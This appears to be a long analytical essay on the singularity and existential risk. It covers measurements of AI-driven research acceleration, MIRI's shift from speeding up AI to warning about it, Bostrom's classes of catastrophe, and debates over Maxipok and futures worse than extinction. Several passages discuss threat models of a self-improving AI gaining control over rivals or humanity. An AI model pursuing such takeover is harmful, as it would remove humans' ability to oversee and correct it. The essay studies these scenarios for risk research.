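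Machine self-improvement may not be fast enough to leave only two outcomes. The quality of the models' final results has doubled about every fifteen months, with no sign of acceleration, while the time they take to reach a good answer has improved much faster. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, which is closer to ordinary research, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance.

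They also searched the models' work for new ideas. None of the 540 final submissions contained a component that was not already in the literature, but neither did any of the human experts' submissions. This makes the result weaker evidence of a limit on self-improvement. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent something.

TasteVal does not measure whether a model can tell which problems are worth solving. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested something closer to that by asking models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and the researchers agreed with one another about 77 per cent of the time. If this kind of judgement improves slowly, people will have to keep choosing the problems, and the speed of self-improvement will depend on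 them.

Jaffe and Sherburn put their result into two existing models of AI progress. In one, from the AI Futures Project, the chance that better research judgement alone produces ever faster doublings rose from 51 to 88 per cent, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. In the other, by Cunningham and colleagues, the self-improvement loop sustained itself for most plausible values, but only in a fully automated laboratory. If a third of research spending still went to people, the loop sustained itself only in the upper half of the plausible range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30 per cent of the budget. Jaffe and Sherburn call these calculations naive extrapolations rather than forecasts. They assume that a trend less than a year old continues, and that large laboratories with thousands of chips behave like a researcher with one.

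### How much time would people have?

This evidence makes a large acceleration over a few years plausible, and perhaps over a year or less if AI takes over the research work that people still do. None of it supports a takeoff within Vinge's 100 hours. The premise of sudden change is therefore much better supported than in 1998, but only for change slow enough to leave people some time to act.

How much developers and governments could do depends on the kind of action. Developers can retrain a faulty model or restrict access to it within weeks, and a government can order a company to stop. Negotiating and enforcing a treaty usually takes years. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects that self-improvement would probably kill everyone if it arrived as fast as METR's figures suggest. But he also notes that laboratories could choose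 to stop, others could stop them, or progress could hit a bottleneck.

Rivals might also keep up. In the example where *k* is 2, a machine one year behind the leader is soon outclassed, but a machine one month behind is at 55 when the leader reaches 100, and may be strong enough to resist it. Whether one machine gains control therefore depends on the size of its lead as well as how fast it improves, and the leaks and imitation Hanson describes would tend to keep leads short.

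The acceleration may also be uneven. Cunningham and colleagues describe a narrow version in which AI becomes extremely good at improving algorithms, and perhaps at mathematics and programming, because it can easily check its answers there. It might improve much more slowly where good data are scarce, so that the wider economy hardly accelerates. They also expect growth spurts. If training a model depends on two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them almost free, overall efficiency only doubles, and further gains depend on improving the other process. A spurt like that could last two years and lead to an outcome between extinction and transcendence, with very capable machines, several competing owners and a public that had no time to prepare.

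## Why did researchers turn from the singularity to existential risk?

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000. The three of them wanted machines to surpass human intelligence as soon as possible. According to MIRI's strategy update of January 2024, the organisation began by assuming that a mind more intelligent than a human's would also be more moral. If that were true, nobody would have to design the machine's aims, and the main danger would be that the machine arrived too late.

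Yudkowsky already took extinction seriously. According to *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, he predicted in 1999 that a nanotechnological catastrophe would come between 2003 and 2015, and he put the chance of human extinction at 70 per cent or more. He saw AI as the remedy at that time, but by 2008 he had come to see it as a likely cause of extinction.

### Yudkowsky's change of mind

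In June 2001, less than a year after the institute opened, Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) described how engineers might build a machine that benefits people and does not harm them. He ruled out safeguards that depend on the machine having limited intelligence or believing something false, because such safeguards would fail as the machine improved. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain the machine by force. Designers would therefore have to make it safe through its goals.

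Yudkowsky was still fairly optimistic. He discussed a version of the story that Bostrom told a year later, about a machine that turns the solar system into a computer to solve a mathematical problem. He argued that the story works only because everyone in the audience recognises the behaviour as unfriendly. He thought that if an AI fully understood the judgement they were using, its designers might not have to compromise. But a machine can understand what people would object to without having the goal of avoiding it. He also still opposed Joy's remedy. In the table of contents, he put a minus sign beside regulation and relinquishment, and a plus sign beside selective support.

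Yudkowsky wrote that success could have arbitrarily large good consequences and failure arbitrarily large bad ones. The ecologist Pueyo (2018) argues in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* that later writers took their framework from this work. They asked whether the first superintelligence would be friendly or hostile. Most of them expected the best or the worst imaginable result, and they treated the choice between the two as a technical problem.

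Pueyo's thought experiment assumes that engineers have solved that problem. Superintelligent machines faithfully serve competing firms, and governments hardly interfere. A firm grows by reinvesting what is left of its output after wages, payments to owners, wear on equipment and taxes, so competition favours firms that reduce all of these. Wages fall to what people need to survive and work, or disappear. Firms that pay dividends to households lose to firms that have no human owners, so even the rich lose that income. Most people gain nothing from the growth, and many may not survive it. This result depends heavily on weak government, since a state that could still tax and regulate the firms might prevent it. But the thought experiment shows that machines can do what their makers want and still leave most people badly off.

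Yudkowsky's more drastic change came in late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he recalls looking back at the AI he had proposed in 1997 and realising what it would have done. Until then he had believed that the singularity was "invulnerable": nanotechnology might wipe out humanity first, but if people survived, the singularity would happen and would be too intelligent to go wrong. Even in 2001, when he was writing about safety, he had not really believed that he could fail. He decided to stop and admit that he was not ready to write code. This was hard to say among AI researchers, who respected people with a program or a funded company and had no name for someone trying to work out what they did not know. MIRI dates its own change of focus to around 2003.

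He also stopped judging his project by comparison with its rivals. He had once argued that if careful people delayed, careless people would win, but he now thought that even the best project could kill everyone. A commenter on the essay, apparently Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, objected that making AI friendly would probably take longer than building the first powerful AI, so anyone who waited was unlikely to be first. Another reader replied that there is no point in finishing sooner unless the plan leads to a good outcome.

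The earlier calculation about haste helps to explain the disagreement. Waiting a year is worthwhile if it raises *q*, the chance of getting the machine's aims right, by more than about *h* times *q*, where *h* is the yearly danger from everything else. Yudkowsky had treated *q* as high, so a year's delay had to raise it by more to be worthwhile. If *h* is 0.5 per cent and *q* is only 1 per cent, the year's work has to add just 0.005 of a percentage point to *q*. Legg's objection in effect raises *h*, because a rival's machine can also destroy humanity. If *h* is 10 per cent, the year's work must add about 0.1 of a percentage point, which is twenty times as much but might still be possible.

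Yudkowsky presented his new position to an academic audience in 2008, in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković. On his website, Yudkowsky describes the chapter as covering advanced AI both as a potential catastrophe and as a potential solution. In it he named the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy, the mistake of assuming that a superintelligence will do something because it can. An example is arguing that the future will be full of enormous cheesecakes because a superintelligence could build them, without showing that it would have a motive to. People make the same mistake if they predict utopia because a superintelligence could cure every disease, or extermination because it could kill everyone. A forecaster has to say which motives engineers are likely to give it, and Yudkowsky thought that good ones were a very small target.

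Yudkowsky explains on the same website why he expects a machine's first motives to last. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not want people to die. For the same reason, a mind that can precisely modify itself would tend to keep its original goals. The first mind intelligent enough to improve itself might therefore determine the whole future. Yudkowsky no longer believed that this future would be good, but he still expected one set of goals to decide it.

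### From the Singularity Institute to MIRI

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Until it closed in 2024, it gave people who studied human extinction a base inside a major university. The Singularity Institute had no university base, and in those years it was building a movement as well as doing research. Yudkowsky's blog posts on reasoning and AI led to the community blog LessWrong. From 2006 to 2012 the Singularity Institute also ran the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that, according to MIRI, covered robotics and regenerative medicine as well as AI.

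In December 2012 Singularity University, a separate organisation in Silicon Valley, bought the Summit. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) told supporters that the institute had agreed to change its name as part of the deal, to reduce confusion between the two brands. The institute also planned to spend a much larger share of its money on research. It became MIRI in January. MIRI (2013) reported that researchers had said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan", and pointed out that university departments tend to choose very general names. A month later, MIRI's new website described a recent shift away from "movement-building".

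The change of name is weak evidence that the institute had rejected the singularity, since it had sold the brand. The bland replacement is more revealing, because it shows how much the staff wanted to attract academic researchers. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* credits Luke Muehlhauser, the executive director from 2011 to 2015, with improving the institute's relations with AI researchers and donors. Muehlhauser is the lukeprog who compiled the timeline of Good's changing views. In the LessWrong discussion *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence*, a reader welcomed the new name because the word "Singularity" had "pretty much lost its meaning".

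Yudkowsky also rejected the word "singularity". He writes on his website that it had a much narrower meaning when he started the institute and has since acquired "all sorts of unsavory connotations". He advises readers to "forget the word" but keeps the idea, restating Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. He also calls everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier completely obsolete, which includes both his plan for reaching the singularity and *Creating Friendly AI*.

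Over 24 years, MIRI reversed its advice about timing and moved much closer to Joy, but it kept both extreme outcomes in its forecasts. It now expects superintelligence to cause human extinction by default, and it wants governments to agree to halt progress towards it. In its 2024 update, it also predicts unprecedented prosperity if humanity gets through the transition safely, and says it would be an enormous tragedy if people never built a superintelligence.

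### Three waves of research

In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres (2024) divide the history of existential-risk studies up to 2020 into three waves. The first began with Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks and combined transhumanism with a form of utilitarianism on which the world becomes better whenever it contains more lives worth living. Bostrom later estimated that computers spread through our supercluster of galaxies could run 10³⁸ simulated human lives every century. Researchers who hoped the singularity would lead to a future like that had a strong reason to study whatever might prevent it, and the technologies that could bring it about were also among the most dangerous.

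Researchers in the first wave classified risks by their causes and looked for ways to stop each cause from leading to disaster. The second wave grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Its members did not have to be transhumanists. They favoured problems that were important, tractable and neglected, and many chose AI safety because few people were working on it, not necessarily because they thought AI was the most likely cause of a catastrophe. The movement also brought in money, which supported MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute and helped to found new centres, including Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012.

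Effective altruists often compare actions by expected value, the method Yudkowsky had recommended to his navigators. Bostrom applied it to a future that might contain 10⁵⁴ years of life. If that estimate has only a 1 per cent chance of being right, and someone reduces the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, the expected gain is 10⁵⁴ × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰, or 10³² years of life. Some critics consider this result a good reason to distrust the method. An expected value calculation can include any number of outcomes, but when one is this large, the differences among ordinary futures hardly affect the total. A researcher who accepts Bostrom's figures may therefore end up comparing a vast future with no future, much as the singularity writers did.

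Researchers in the third wave study how disasters spread through connected systems. Beard and Torres describe a 2018 paper in which Shahar Avin and colleagues look for a critical system that could fail, a mechanism that could carry the failure around the world, and a reason people might not stop it. An asteroid and a nuclear war have different causes, but both could fill the sky with dust or soot and ruin harvests everywhere, so large stores of food would help against either.

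Karin Kuhlemann, another member of this wave, contrasts "sexy" risks with "unsexy" ones. Sexy risks fit neatly into an academic discipline, strike suddenly and come from impressive technology. Unsexy risks, such as the loss of topsoil, build up slowly through ordinary behaviour and are quite likely to do great harm short of extinction. A sudden intelligence explosion is plainly a sexy risk. That may help explain why it attracted so much attention, but it does not make the risk small.

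Beard and Torres warn that their waves are not cohesive schools and that no wave replaced an earlier one. Many scholars have moved between waves without noticing any great change of mind. Beard and Torres also say that Yudkowsky founded his institute, MIRI, in 2005, but MIRI's own history gives 2000, and a note that Yudkowsky added to his plan for reaching the singularity gives July of that year. The later date would make the institute look like a product of Bostrom's new field, when in fact it is older than his paper and began by trying to speed up AI.

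### Inevitable or likely

Existential-risk researchers also became more cautious about whether superintelligence would arrive. Fisher and Severini call people who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists". Strong transformationalists, such as Vinge and Kurzweil, consider this inevitable, while weak ones consider it likely. In 2009, for example, Bostrom wrote that the arrival of posthumans depended on technology continuing to advance and superintelligence being feasible. He thought both conditions would probably hold but that neither was certain.

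Fisher and Severini suspect that the weak group kept more of the old view than it admitted. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom set aside Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments about dates and relied on surveys of experts. But about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences the pollsters had run, and only 31 per cent of the people approached in the most recent survey replied. People who already believed in the singularity may have been more willing to answer, in which case Bostrom reintroduced their assumptions by using the surveys as data.

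The sampling problem is real, as the pollsters acknowledged. But it doesn't show what the respondents based their answers on, since someone might go to a conference on advanced AI because they have good reasons to expect it. The distinction between strong and weak also concerns only the first premise of the two-outcome view, that superhuman intelligence will come. A person can give superhuman intelligence a 60 per cent chance of arriving this century and still be sure that it will lead to either extinction or transcendence.

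Fisher and Severini add that believing the singularity is inevitable can help make it so. If governments and companies are convinced that somebody will build the machine, each has a reason to build it first. Vinge thought this competition made the singularity impossible to prevent, but on Fisher and Severini's account, the competition depends partly on that belief.

### The comparison with religion

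Several critics think the two-outcome view is a religious expectation in technical language. The religion scholar Robert Geraci argued in *Apocalyptic AI* (2008) that Moravec and Kurzweil promise much the same as Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writers, including escape from a corrupt world into a perfect one. In the same book as Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, the sociologist James Hughes compared some expectations about technology with millennialism, the belief in a coming transformation after which everything will be different. He warned that such expectations can distort judgements of risk. Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres, the co-author of the history of the three waves, argued in 2024 that the pursuit of human-level AI rests on a group of ideologies with roots in eugenics.

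Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, compares warnings about AI to apocalyptic stories. In Thelot's outline, such a story begins with a flawed world and a prophecy, followed by a time of suffering, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue and finally a utopia. In the AI version, human bodies and minds are flawed, superintelligence is the prophecy, lost jobs are the suffering, a machine with the wrong goals is the threat, and the researcher who aligns it is the saviour. Thelot concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

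The resemblance to religion is strongest for the optimists. Kurzweil called the singularity our destiny, and when a documentary maker asked him whether God exists, he answered, "Not yet." The resemblance is weaker for people who expect extinction, which would leave nobody to redeem. Beard and Torres point out that in religious accounts of the end of the world, humanity always survives somewhere, whether on Earth, in an afterlife or through rebirth. Thelot also treats the catastrophe as a necessary step towards paradise, whereas Yudkowsky thinks it would make paradise impossible. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Yudkowsky told the journalist Horgan that he wasn't religious in any way. That doesn't settle the matter, because someone can inherit a pattern of thought without the faith that produced it.

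But even a perfect resemblance would not make the prediction false. Thelot's own example of a secular rescue is a team of scientists who divert an asteroid at the last second. That story has the same shape, and large asteroids do hit the Earth. Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest, proposed that the universe began in a very dense state. Some physicists distrusted his theory because it sounded like Genesis, but astronomers later found good evidence for it. Beard and Torres likewise accept that the first wave's unusual values do not necessarily undermine the truth of its claims.

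The comparison can still weaken one kind of evidence for a prediction, the fact that many intelligent people believe it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that you give a prediction a 20 per cent chance before hearing anyone else's opinion, and that people would come to believe it with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.3 if it were false. When you learn that they do believe it, you should raise your estimate to 43 per cent. If you then discover that people like such stories so much that they would believe this one with probability 0.9 even if it were false, you should return to 20 per cent. Their belief no longer counts as evidence for the prediction, but this gives you no reason to go below your original estimate. Arguments about how machines acquire goals have to be judged separately.

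Thelot also mentions a list of more than 200 predictions of the end of the world. A failed prediction counts against the person who made it, as Yudkowsky's forecast about nanotechnology counted against him when 2015 ended. But a list of predicted extinctions can contain only failures, however dangerous the world is, because nobody would be left to record a success.

The critics are more persuasive when they point to habits that forecasters might have inherited without noticing, such as expecting a single decisive moment, treating the future as settled (which Sandberg had already complained about in 1998), and talking of humanity being saved or lost as a whole. Thelot asks who would be saved, and doubts that the means of leaving the body or the planet would reach anyone outside a small elite. If ten thousand people copied themselves into computers while eight billion others remained in poverty,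 humanity would not be extinct, but very few people would have transcended.

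## Which outcomes lie between extinction and the best future?

Many possible futures lie between extinction and transcendence, and researchers needed a way to describe how bad they would be. Bostrom made a start in 2002 by dividing existential disasters into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers.

In a bang, intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, either accidental or deliberate. A terrorist might release an engineered virus that spreads for a long time before it kills. Bostrom noted that Australian researchers working on a mouse contraceptive had accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed half of the vaccinated animals.

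In a crunch, people survive but can never become posthuman. If a war destroyed modern industry, for example, earlier generations might already have used up the coal, oil and ores that a primitive society can reach.

A shriek is an outcome in which a posthuman world comes into being but achieves only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In one scenario Bostrom imagined, one of the first people to upload their mind sets off an intelligence explosion, gets far enough ahead to stop anyone else from uploading, and shapes the future to their own selfish tastes.

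A whimper is a gradual and irreversible loss of what people value in a posthuman civilisation, and it could happen without anyone wanting it. Uploads and machine minds could copy themselves almost instantly, so they might evolve very quickly. Minds that spend some of their resources on what Bostrom called hobbies would multiply more slowly than minds that spend everything on growth. If the two groups start out equal, and hobbyists grow by 90 per cent a year while their rivals grow by 100 per cent, hobbyists will make up about 0.6 per cent of the population after a century. They would keep what they own if property were perfectly secure, but otherwise they might die out. A tax on their rivals could save them, but societies that imposed it would fall behind any society that didn't.

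*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) replaced these nicknames with four classes based on technological maturity, the state in which a civilisation's productivity and control over nature are close to the highest feasible level.

| Class | Technological maturity | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Never reached | A virus kills everyone |
| Permanent stagnation | Never reached, though people survive | A world regime blocks new technology for ever |
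| Flawed realisation | Reached in a way that wastes most of its value | Machines replace people and are not conscious |
| Subsequent ruination | Reached with good prospects, which people later lose | Hostile aliens conquer a thriving civilisation |

Several futures from earlier writers fit this scheme. Vinge's Wheel of Time, in which civilisation keeps falling and recovering, is a form of permanent stagnation. Bostrom doubted that such a pattern could last, because the same kind of disaster would have to bring down every civilisation without ever killing everyone, however hard people tried to learn from the previous collapse. If each cycle had a 10 per cent chance of ending in extinction or escape, the pattern would have only a 12 per cent chance of lasting twenty cycles. Good's zombie world, a complex society of machines with no conscious beings to find it interesting, is a flawed realisation.

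Bostrom counted any intelligent life from Earth as "humanity". If a superintelligence killed every person and went on to build an advanced civilisation, the event would therefore count as a flawed realisation, though most people would call it extinction.

### Where Bostrom drew the line

Bostrom's classes cover many futures besides extinction and transcendence, but his rule for choosing between actions, which he called Maxipok, divides them only by whether they avoid existential disaster. The rule is to maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids such a disaster. He offered it as a rule of thumb for anyone acting on behalf of humanity as a whole, and recognised that people have other moral aims.

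If ten billion people lived contentedly with roughly today's technology until the Earth became uninhabitable in about a billion years, they would never reach technological maturity. This future therefore counts as permanent stagnation, and Maxipok gives no reason to prefer it to everyone dying next year. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that a failure to develop technological civilisation would itself be an existential disaster, and in 2013 he described the other three classes of existential risk as comparable in seriousness to extinction.

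Bostrom therefore still divided futures into two groups, but he moved the line between them. Good's choice was between utopia and extermination, with nothing in between. Bostrom described the possibilities between these in detail, then grouped many of them with extinction. It is unclear exactly where his line falls, because he wrote that a flawed realisation achieves only "a small part" of the possible value without saying how small.

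Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, described a case that is hard to classify, in which a totalitarian regime takes over the Earth and leaves humanity only a slight chance of ever escaping. It would be strange not to call this an existential catastrophe, because it is the sort of event that people who use the term want to prevent. But Bostrom's definition requires a permanent loss, so the takeover would not qualify if humanity did escape. Cotton-Barratt and Ord proposed instead that an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value.

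To illustrate their example with invented numbers, suppose a free future is worth 100, permanent life under the regime is worth nothing, and the chance of escape is 10 per cent. The takeover reduces the expected value from 100 to 10. If the regime then makes escape impossible, the remaining 10 is lost, which is a second existential catastrophe. If people overthrow the regime, the expected value returns to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord called such a large gain an "existential eucatastrophe", using J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale, and thought the origin of life was probably one. They called the chance of a eucatastrophe "existential hope".

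This definition handles partial losses well, but someone still has to decide what counts as a large fraction. It also depends on objective probabilities, which nobody can look up for an unprecedented situation. Fractions can also mislead when some futures have negative value. If good futures add 50 to the expected value and terrible ones subtract 49, the total is 1, and a small extra risk of a terrible future can eliminate all of it.

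### Futures worse than extinction

Bostrom acknowledged in 2002 that the egoistic upload's world might be "worse than worthless". If extinction has a value of zero, a future like that has a negative value. Researchers call the risk of an enormous amount of suffering an s-risk.

The philosopher William MacAskill and Guive Assadi give an extreme example in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). In Common-sense Infernotopia, all the resources of the solar system support a huge number of beings who live very long lives of excruciating suffering. Someone who foresees this future could use a technology that will either end civilisation painlessly beforehand or make the hell ten times larger. If a hell ten times larger is ten times as bad, the gamble is worth taking only when the chance of a painless end is above 90 per cent. The paper gives the condition as a chance below 10 per cent, but that limit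 applies to the chance of the larger hell.

Maxipok, the rule of maximizing the chance of an okay outcome, gives no reason to prefer the painless end to infernotopia because both are existential disasters, yet almost anyone would prefer the painless end.

In the discussion of *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version of the paper, a reader doubted that such a future would come about, arguing that few beings who can end their own lives will go on living if they consider their lives worse than death. The reader made an exception for suffering created deliberately as a threat. The argument is a good reason to think that free people would not stay in Infernotopia, but farm animals have no such choice, and the owners of digital minds might not give them one either.

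### Preventing extinction or improving survival

The number of grades of outcome affects what people should do even if no future is worse than extinction. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of extinction (worth 0), a 60 per cent chance of a mediocre future (worth 0.2) and a 20 per cent chance of the best future (worth 1). The expected value is 0.32.

One project would reduce the probability of extinction by 5 percentage points. Those points would be divided between the two futures in which humanity survives, in proportion to their current probabilities, so the mediocre future would gain 3.75 points and the best future 1.25. Another project would leave the risk of extinction unchanged and move 5 points from the mediocre future to the best one.

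| Project | Gain if the mediocre future is worth 0.2 | Gain if all survival is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent extinction | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Improve survival | 0.04 | 0 |

If a mediocre future has a value of 0.2, improving the future humanity gets if it survives does twice as much good as preventing extinction. Someone who counts all survival as equally good will see no point in trying to improve that future. Preventing extinction is the better project if the mediocre future's value is above about 0.43. Even at 0.2, preventing extinction does more good per pound if each point costs more than twice as much to move in the project to improve survival.

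Maxipok could recommend either project, depending on whether the mediocre future counts as okay. If it does, preventing extinction raises the chance of an okay outcome by 5 points and improving survival does not raise it at all. If a value of 0.2 is low enough to make the mediocre future a flawed realisation, only the best future is okay, so preventing extinction raises the chance by 1.25 points and improving survival raises it by 5.

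In *Better Futures*, a series of essays for Forethought, MacAskill (2025) argued that improving the future if humanity survives deserves about as much priority as ensuring that it survives. The argument uses a simple model, summarised in Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, in which the value of the future is the chance that humanity survives multiplied by how good the future will be if it does. Survival here means avoiding extinction and anything else that soon locks in a nearly worthless future.

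MacAskill thinks survival is more than 80 per cent likely, but that the surviving future will probably be less than a tenth as good as the best feasible one. If extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1, a survival chance of exactly 80 per cent and a future exactly a tenth as good as the best give an expected value of 0.08. Guaranteeing survival would add 0.02, while making the surviving future as good as possible would add 0.72. These are upper limits, since nobody knows how to do either completely, and MacAskill accepts that work on improving survival is probably less tractable.

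The low figure for the surviving future comes from the view that only a narrow range of futures would be mostly great, which MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse defend in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*. They define the best feasible future as one that goes better than 99.99 per cent of the possibilities, and call a future mostly great if it has at least half that value. In one of their models, the value of the future is the product of many factors, so a civilisation that scores 80 per cent on each of ten factors achieves only 11 per cent of the possible value.

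The critique *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* points out that if the model has hundreds of factors, the average future might have 10⁻²⁰ of the value of a near-best one. Improving the future we get if we survive would then be astronomically more important than ensuring that we survive. That seems a good reason to distrust a model with so many factors. Such a model would also nearly bring back the two-outcome view, because almost every future would be either close to the best or close to worthless by comparison.

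*Convergence and Compromise*, a later essay in the series, argues that a narrow target is not necessarily unlikely to be reached. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but aircraft are common because people try to build them. A contributor to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* also observed that a future with a tiny fraction of the best feasible value could still be far better than the present.

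### Are most futures either superb or nearly worthless?

Maxipok would be good advice if most futures were either superb or nearly worthless. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy. It holds that the possible values of the future fall into two clusters whatever anyone does, so people can only move probability from the bad cluster to the good one. Bostrom had recognised that his approach depended on something like this. He wrote that if many scenarios were about equally plausible and varied continuously, existential risk would be "a less useful tool for thinking about our choices".

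He also argued that two clusters were likely because many sufficiently good civilisations would gradually approach "the optimal track". In 1998 he had expected several tracks, one for each value that influential people might hold. MacAskill and Assadi's objection is closer to his earlier view. They imagine an immortal dictator who controls everything. The dictator might learn what is good but not care, or might avoid any argument that could change their mind. The result could lie anywhere between the worst and the best.

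Dichotomy might also be true because there is a limit to how good a future can be. MacAskill and Assadi describe a peaceful world of a hundred billion happy people, and suggest that no better future would justify exposing it to a 99.9 per cent risk of painless extinction. If so, this world may be close to the limit, and most futures in which people survive might get close too. For this argument to work, the limit has to be low enough for most survivors to reach, but high enough that humanity is not already near it. Infernotopia is a further problem, because there seems to be no similar limit on how bad a future can be.

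The best use of resources might be so much better than any other likely use that everything else is nearly worthless by comparison. The evidence from human experience is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness and loudness rise only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasure may work similarly. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic.

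Their strongest argument is that different groups might divide up the future, which would allow intermediate values even if each group's territory is either superb or worthless. If people who make the best use of resources control 30 per cent of the star systems and the rest produce almost nothing of value, the future is worth about 0.3.

MacAskill and Assadi are also fairly optimistic about avoiding futures that nobody chooses, like Bostrom's whimper. They doubt that evolutionary pressure could force every society into the same form, because people will probably come to understand such pressures and coordinate to prevent them. But in Bostrom's account, coordination fails if even one society refuses to join, and an authority strong enough to prevent refusals might do great harm itself.

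MacAskill and Assadi's own main example shows how much harm. Terrorists with advanced biological weapons have a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction this century. A strong world government would remove that risk, but it would also lock in authoritarian control and make civilisation 5 per cent worse at all future times. To compare the options, they split the effect of any action into two parts:

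change in expected value = (*P*₁ − *P*₀)*K*₀ + *P*₁(*K*₁ − *K*₀)

*P* is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, and *K* is the average value of the future if people avoid it. The subscript 0 means without the action, and 1 means with it. If the undamaged future is worth 1, the world government adds 0.01 by preventing extinction and subtracts 0.05 by making survival worse, a net loss of 0.04, but Maxipok still recommends it. On these figures, the government would be worth having only if it removed a risk of more than 5 per cent.

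This result depends on the harm being permanent. If the authoritarian control ended after a thousand years, the loss would be trivial compared with a future of a billion years, and Maxipok would give the right answer. MacAskill and Assadi reply that institutions could become permanent once advanced AI can enforce them, because digital agents can store exact copies of themselves and check that their goals have not changed. They think some form of lock-in this century is at least as likely as human extinction.

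### In defence of Maxipok

Cotton-Barratt, who had helped write the 2015 definition, defended Maxipok in comments collected in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*. He objected that a heuristic cannot be false. He argued that it should be judged by how often it is good advice compared with other heuristics people might use, which one example of it failing does not settle. He also doubted that Bostrom would have accepted the strict version of Maxipok that MacAskill and Assadi attack.

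Cotton-Barratt found a weaker form of Dichotomy more plausible. He suggested that most of the things that could be locked in and would move humanity away from the best outcomes would leave the future less than 10 per cent as good as it would otherwise have been. They would therefore count as existential catastrophes, which someone following Maxipok would already be trying to prevent. He accepted some exceptions, such as a universe divided evenly between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that doesn't. If he is right, a world government that makes everything exactly 5 per cent worse is an unusual case.

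One reader of *Against Maxipok* defended the rule in another way, arguing that if space is divided among a vast number of groups, their differences will average out and most surviving futures will have similar total value. Surviving until the division would then matter most. This is a good reply as long as nothing people do now can affect most of the groups at once, but a shared founding law or a widely copied AI might.

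Another reader thought Maxipok would be easier to coordinate around. America, China and Russia might agree not to take actions that would end the world, but they are much less likely to agree on which values to make permanent. This is probably the best practical argument for the rule, and it doesn't depend on Dichotomy. MacAskill and Assadi would replace Maxipok with a focus on "grand challenges", where decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent. Rival governments would have trouble agreeing even on which challenges qualify.

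### Who decides what a good future is?

All these gradings require a theory of value. Bostrom said that extinction and permanent stagnation are matters of fact, while the other two classes involve a judgement about what is desirable. An observer could tell whether a society had stagnated without making a value judgement, but treating stagnation as a catastrophe comparable to extinction requires one.

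Bostrom based his judgement on the assumptions, made for simplicity, that lives usually have positive value and that this value adds up regardless of when people live. If Earth can support a billion people at a time for another billion years, there could be at least 10¹⁶ more lives. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war ends civilisation for good. He expected most people to think the opposite. Someone who cares mainly about people already alive could reasonably disagree with Parfit.

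A delay can also be catastrophic under a different assumption about which futures are desirable. In 2002 Bostrom considered, without endorsing it, the view that a desirable future must include as many as possible of the people now living. On that view, a smooth transition to a posthuman world after eighty years would be a shriek, because nearly everyone alive today would have died before it happened. Under another theory, the same transition could be a triumph.

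*Democratising Risk* argues that the field's scale of outcomes rests on transhumanist and utilitarian ideals, which the first wave of researchers shared but most people do not. The objection is strongest when applied to permanent stagnation. A religious community that wants its descendants to live as it does now would call a billion years of that life a success, but under Bostrom's definition it would be an existential catastrophe.

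Bostrom argued that many moral outlooks support reducing existential risk. He quoted the philosopher Robert Adams, who regarded humanity's future as a vast shared project that deserves some loyalty, and suggested that people may also have a duty to pass on what they inherited from their ancestors. These are good reasons to prevent extinction, but they give much less support to the rest of his scheme, because people can continue a project or pass on an inheritance without ever approaching technological maturity.

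Bostrom's better argument is that nobody knows what the best future would be. If a reliable genie offered humanity one wish, people might unanimously choose a future that turned out to be dismal. He therefore wanted to preserve humanity's ability to recognise what is valuable and to act on it. Someone who doubts transhumanist ideals can accept this, since it leaves open whether people should become posthuman. *Beyond Maxipok* similarly argues that the world should prepare for a good process of collective reflection without yet committing to a particular version.

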